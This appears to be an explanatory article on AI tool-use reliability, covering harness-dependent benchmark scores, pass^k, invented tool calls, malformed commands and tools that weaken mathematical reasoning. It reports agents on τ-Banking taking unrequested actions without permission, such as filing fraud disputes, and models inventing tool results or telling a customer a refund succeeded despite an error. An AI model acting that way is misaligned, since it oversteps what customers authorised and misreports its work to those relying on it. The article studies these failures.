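Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, so the models' task was to rewrite it in steps small enough for a computer to check. A formalisation of that length almost certainly took many rounds of errors and corrections, which would make it the clearest of these cases of a checker guiding the work. None of the three cases includes a matched attempt by the same model without a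 checker, so they show what a model and checker can do together but don't measure how much the checker contributed.

### Crediting the network or the system

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same weights scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own software. The higher score does depend on the harness, but the harness can't account for it by itself, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two settings in July and scored only 38.3%.

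How much of the gain is attributed to the network and how much to the harness depends on which is changed first. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, a difference of 86.6 points. Changing the harness first adds 25.0 points, and the new network then adds 61.6. Changing the network first adds 49.4 points, and the adapter then adds 37.2. Neither order is more correct, because the better network also made better use of the better memory. The calculation is rough, since Sol's scores are from the public games and Astra's are from a separate set that ARC Prize keeps semi-private.

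The system's score is the relevant one for someone who wants a job done. A company that uses GPT-6.2 can leave retained reasoning on and has no reason to care how the model would play without it. The 2015 claim was also about systems, and Zaremba and Sutskever would presumably have counted the tape as part of the achievement.

Knowing how much the network itself contributes helps predict what happens when the interface changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored almost 48 points lower on the standard harness than with an adapter, while Fable 5.2 scored about 17 or 19 points lower, if its 97.7% is an adapter score. Argon's performance evidently depended more on one particular way of preserving its reasoning. This difference, which can't be seen from the adapter scores alone, is useful to a buyer who plans to put a model into unfamiliar software.

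Some of the skill is in the network even when an interface is necessary. On the standard harness, the interface gave GPT-6 Astra only blank space for notes. The model had to decide what to write, and it invented a compact notation. One note recorded the level, the rotation of a mechanism and the lengths of its parts in a single line, and another gave an ordered plan of moves. The earlier model benefited far less from the space it had. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, sees this notation as vindicating his long-standing argument that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works or how robust the ability is.

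## How reliably language models use their tools

A tool can remove one kind of error and add others. Suppose a customer asks an online shop's language model to refund a water bottle. The refund can go wrong at five points:

1. The model decides whether it needs a tool. It may trust the price that the customer mentions when it should look up the order.
2. It chooses a tool. It may pick the one for exchanges instead of the one for returns, or invent one that doesn't exist.
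3. It writes the command. It may enter the wrong item number or break the required format.
4. The tool runs. It may time out or return an outdated price.
5. The model reads the reply. It may overlook an error message and tell the customer that the money is on its way.

Longer tasks involve many steps. If each of twenty steps succeeds 98% of the time and errors are independent, the probability that all twenty succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

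Checking and retrying can make a twenty-step task much more reliable. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of error, a check catches 90% of errors, and the model retries once when an error is caught. A step then fails if the check misses the error (0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002) or if the retry also fails (0.02 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.00036). All twenty steps succeed about 95% of the time, compared with 67% without checks. But models often repeat their mistakes, and if half of the retries fail, the success rate is only about 80%. Some steps are also unsafe to repeat, since a second refund command may pay the customer twice.

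Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning*, measured the benefit of retrying on 200 tasks from ToolBench, an early benchmark of real-world tools. A search method that could back up and try a different tool raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 54.0% to 69.5% but used about 2.5 times as many tokens. It also raised a DeepSeek model's success rate from 40% to 55%, even though that model named a nonexistent tool in 16.9% of its choices, up from 0.6%. Naming a nonexistent tool does little harm if the software rejects the name and the search continues.

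### The chance of succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that all k independent attempts at a task succeed. Pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, rises with k, while pass^k falls. A model that completes a task 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight. Pass@k suits problems for which a test can pick out the right answer, but it is less suitable for tasks such as issuing refunds, where a failed attempt harms the customer even if other attempts would have succeeded.

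To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes and average this over the tasks:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With three successes in four attempts, pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%, while pass@2 is 100%.

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the model under test uses tools to read and change a shop's or airline's database while following a written policy. Software then compares the database with the correct final state. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and about 25% on all of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only 0.61⁸, or 2%, on all eight. GPT-4o must therefore have completed some tasks very reliably and others rarely.

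Later benchmarks use the same measure. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds a banking test, τ-Banking, with 97 tasks and 698 documents that the model has to search to find the bank's rules and even the names of some tools. Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, gives newer results on its page *τ-knowledge*. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports on a trained model with 32 billion parameters, and *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tests models on xiangqi (Chinese chess). The last column of the table shows what pass^k would be if all tasks were equally hard.

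| Model and test | k | One attempt | All k attempts | All k, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIGEN-32B, retail | 4 | 81.6% | 56.1% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.2, τ-Banking | 4 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5, τ-Banking | 4 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, xiangqi | 3 | 22.1% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5, xiangqi | 3 | 9.0% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Gemini solved 38.7% of the xiangqi cases at least once in three attempts, more than six times the share it solved every time. Sierra reports that scores on τ-Banking more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%. Part of that rise may come from how the models searched, since Shi and colleagues had already measured 13.4% for GPT-5.2 with a different search method. Artificial Analysis has since published single-attempt scores of 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max and just over 50% for two other models. The benchmark has about a hundred tasks, too few for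 a one-point difference between these models to be meaningful.

On the older customer-service tasks, single-attempt scores are much higher. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 completed 99.4% of telecom tasks and 84.5% of retail tasks in a Japanese version of the benchmark. For any mix of easy and hard tasks, pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k. If those averages are accurate, Fable 5 would complete at least 95% of the telecom tasks eight times running, but the minimum for retail is only 26%. Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench* calls reliable customer service "table stakes" for current models, which fits the telecom result better than the retail one.

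Faulty tests complicate these figures, because a wrong answer key makes a dependable model appear to fail every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, left out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each remaining task and on 165 general assistant tasks. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 at 90% success and 0 at 50%. Consistency was low for all the models. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, but this doesn't mean they were as good at the tasks, because consistent failure also scores highly. Pass^k is a more useful measure for someone who needs the task done.

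Newer models also vary from run to run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined 180 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Over five runs, 68 of these passes moved into a different result band, including 21 of Claude Fable 5.1's 43.

### Invented tools and unrequested actions

Sometimes a model should not call a tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests that required one particular tool, which the model was not given. The two test conditions gave it either no tools or an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one, before and after reward training on other tool-use tasks.

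| Training | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Reward on the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Rewards, calling tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Rewards, reasoning before each call | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the jump in invented tool calls mainly to the reasoning step. However, the model that reasoned also learned the training tasks much better, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of a stronger habit of using tools. In another experiment, training on school mathematics without tools also increased the invented calls, which supports their explanation.

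The effect was smaller in newer models. Switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its error rate from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tool and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant one. The second increase, 4.1 points, is about one standard error. A model that rarely invents a tool when it has none may therefore still misuse a tool it is given. Further training on preferred and rejected responses reduced the problem but substantially lowered performance on ordinary tasks.

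CAR-bench tests the same weakness in a simulated car assistant with 58 tools and 19 rules. *TRACE* (2026) explains that some CAR-bench tasks remove a tool, a parameter or a result that the model needs, and that the model passes only if it admits that something is missing. The main score, pass^3, requires the model to pass a task in all three attempts, so a model that invents a result even once gets no credit for that task.

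Unnecessary tool calls range from harmless to harmful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a large Qwen3 model that worked out its answer in text and then ran Python to confirm it, which takes time but could catch a mistake. In another example, using a Python tool led the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to a long and incorrect solution to a competition problem. These single cases don't show how common either pattern is. Unnecessary calls are riskier when the tool changes something. Sierra found that many models on τ-Banking took the right actions and then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card.

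### Malformed commands

Strong models now rarely fail because they format a command incorrectly, but weak ones still do. The original scoring of the benchmark τ-bench hid these failures. Yano and colleagues found that its software treated empty responses and malformed tool calls as technical faults, retried them up to three times, and then dropped the attempt from the average. Under this rule, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on airline tasks, but it scored 28.7% when those attempts were counted as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores changed by less than four points in every domain.

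Unfamiliar syntax makes commands harder for models to write. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tests models on particle physics software. Twenty of its tasks come with a structured description of the command, and eight require the software's own syntax. GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen3 14B each passed 14 of the 20 described tasks, but on the other eight, GPT-4.1 passed five and Qwen3 14B passed none. A good description can thus make up for knowledge that a small model lacks.

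Valid tool calls don't guarantee a correct result. On 15 τ-bench tasks in *Stateful CARS* (2026), the older Claude Haiku 3 made 36 invalid calls and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made four. Sonnet still failed eight tasks, so at least four of its failures involved no invalid call.

### Changed and faulty tools

Language models in 2024 were sensitive to details that should not matter. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the list of tools, the DeepSeek model's success rate on one set of tasks fell from 41% to 27%, though GPT-3.5's barely changed. Adding related but useless tools lowered GPT-3.5's success rate from 55.0% to 47.5%. Replacing OpenAI's standard format for tool calls with custom instructions lowered the rate for another version of GPT-3.5 from 55% to 40%, whereas more detailed instructions raised Llama 3 70B's from 8% to 30%.

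Rabanser and colleagues found newer models much more robust. They renamed tool parameters, changed date and data formats, and separately made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy. Rewording the user's request without changing its meaning reduced accuracy more.

Technical failures, such as timeouts and refused logins, usually produce a visible error, and a model can handle them by trying again. If each call fails independently 20% of the time, three in a row fail less than 1% of the time. A believable wrong answer produces no visible error. Models can also ignore a correct reply. In one τ-Banking task, the bank's system showed that a dispute was still under review, but the customer claimed that it had been approved, and many models paid out the credit. Shi and colleagues attributed about 4% of failures to this kind of misplaced trust.

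Some errors come entirely from a mismatch between a tool and its description. Yano and colleagues compared their benchmark, a careful translation, with a machine translation in which the descriptions were in Japanese but the tools still expected English arguments. When GLM-5.2 made 342 attempts at retail tasks in the machine translation, a language model that judged the failures attributed 54 to the test software, compared with four in the careful translation. A better model can't reliably avoid such failures, because it is following the description it is given.

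The company that runs a model can also affect how reliably it uses tools. OpenRouter continuously tests the same models on different providers' computers and uses the results to decide where to send requests with tool calls, according to its *τ²-Bench* page. GPT-5.1 had the highest score on the page's airline test on November 20, 2026, at 80.0%, although it was a fairly old model by then.

### When code replaces reasoning

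Even when a tool works correctly, a model that uses it can produce a worse argument. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. For example, if a problem asks for the smallest value of an expression, a model with Python may try thousands of inputs and report the smallest result without proving that no other input gives a smaller one.

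Python raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. Accuracy rose by 19.3 points for o4-mini but fell by 1.3 points for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5 compared the reasoning with and without Python when the final answer was correct, and on average it preferred the reasoning without Python 52.4% of the time. Arithmetic errors became rarer with Python, but errors of logic and unsupported assumptions became more common for nearly all the models.

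The preference is slight on average and differs between models. GPT-5 judged the reasoning with Python to be better for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy rose most. But a separate model that checks individual steps rated Opus's steps as 57.8% accurate with Python and 77.9% without. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found that the reasoning got worse as the number of tool calls rose, but harder problems may both require more calls and have answers that are harder to justify.

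They then told GPT-4.1 to treat the code's output as a hint and derive the solution mathematically. The judge slightly preferred the resulting reasoning, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Relying on the code's output is often an improvement for someone who needs only the number, but it can make a correct answer incomplete for someone who needs a proof.

### Where tools reduce errors most

Tools help language models most clearly with exact calculation. Lin and Xu describe solutions in which the model plans the method in text and uses Python for a long series of vector calculations, because it would likely make a mistake doing them by hand. The model still has to set up the calculation correctly, but the interpreter then performs every operation without error.

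*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which the benefit came from running the code. After a model had solved one step of a long problem with a program, the researchers disabled execution for the next step. The model kept the program and its output and could revise its answer up to three times, but this helped little. On a much later step, a model with 30 billion parameters often needed to run code only once, while one with 4 billion needed several rounds of running and correcting its program.

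Retrieval helps most when the model lacks a fact and detects that it does. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) uses 200 questions that a 7-billion-parameter model failed in all five attempts without tools. The table shows how often each version of the model gave a confident wrong answer.

| Version | Confident wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Original, no tools | 62% |
| Original, optional tools | 41% |
| Search-R1 reward training (Jin and colleagues) | 24% |
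| Reward training with separate credit for each part of an attempt | 9% |

Access to tools removed a third of the wrong answers, and training removed most of the rest. The researchers chose questions that the model could not answer from memory, which favours retrieval. A model can also give fewer wrong answers by declining to answer, so correct answers may not have risen by as much as wrong answers fell.

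To complete the tasks in τ-Banking, models have to find the right documents and apply them correctly. Without the documents, they completed about 2% of the tasks. With search, the best result at launch was 25.5%. When Shi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 exactly the documents it needed, it completed 39.7% and still failed more than half of the tasks. Under one policy, for example, a credit limit can't be raised while a dispute is open, so the model has to handle the dispute and the request for a higher limit in the right order.

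Tools thus reduce errors most on tasks where one command can complete the hardest step and the result is easy to check, such as doing a calculation, looking up a missing fact or writing a program that has tests. The errors that tools introduce are more likely to outweigh those they prevent when no suitable tool exists, the user needs a justification, or the task requires many dependent actions that are hard to undo. τ-Banking tasks require 9.5 tool calls on average, and a single wrong change to the database fails the task.

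Developers can make long tasks safer by moving rules out of the model's instructions and into the tools. In τ-bench, the software rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile and returns an error message that the model can act on. But it doesn't check how many bags the model charges an airline passenger for, so a mistake there goes straight into the database. *Policy as Code* (2026) writes fixed rules into the code of CAR-bench's tools, so the model no longer has to remember them. This works only for rules that a programmer can state exactly, and the model still has to understand what the customer wants.
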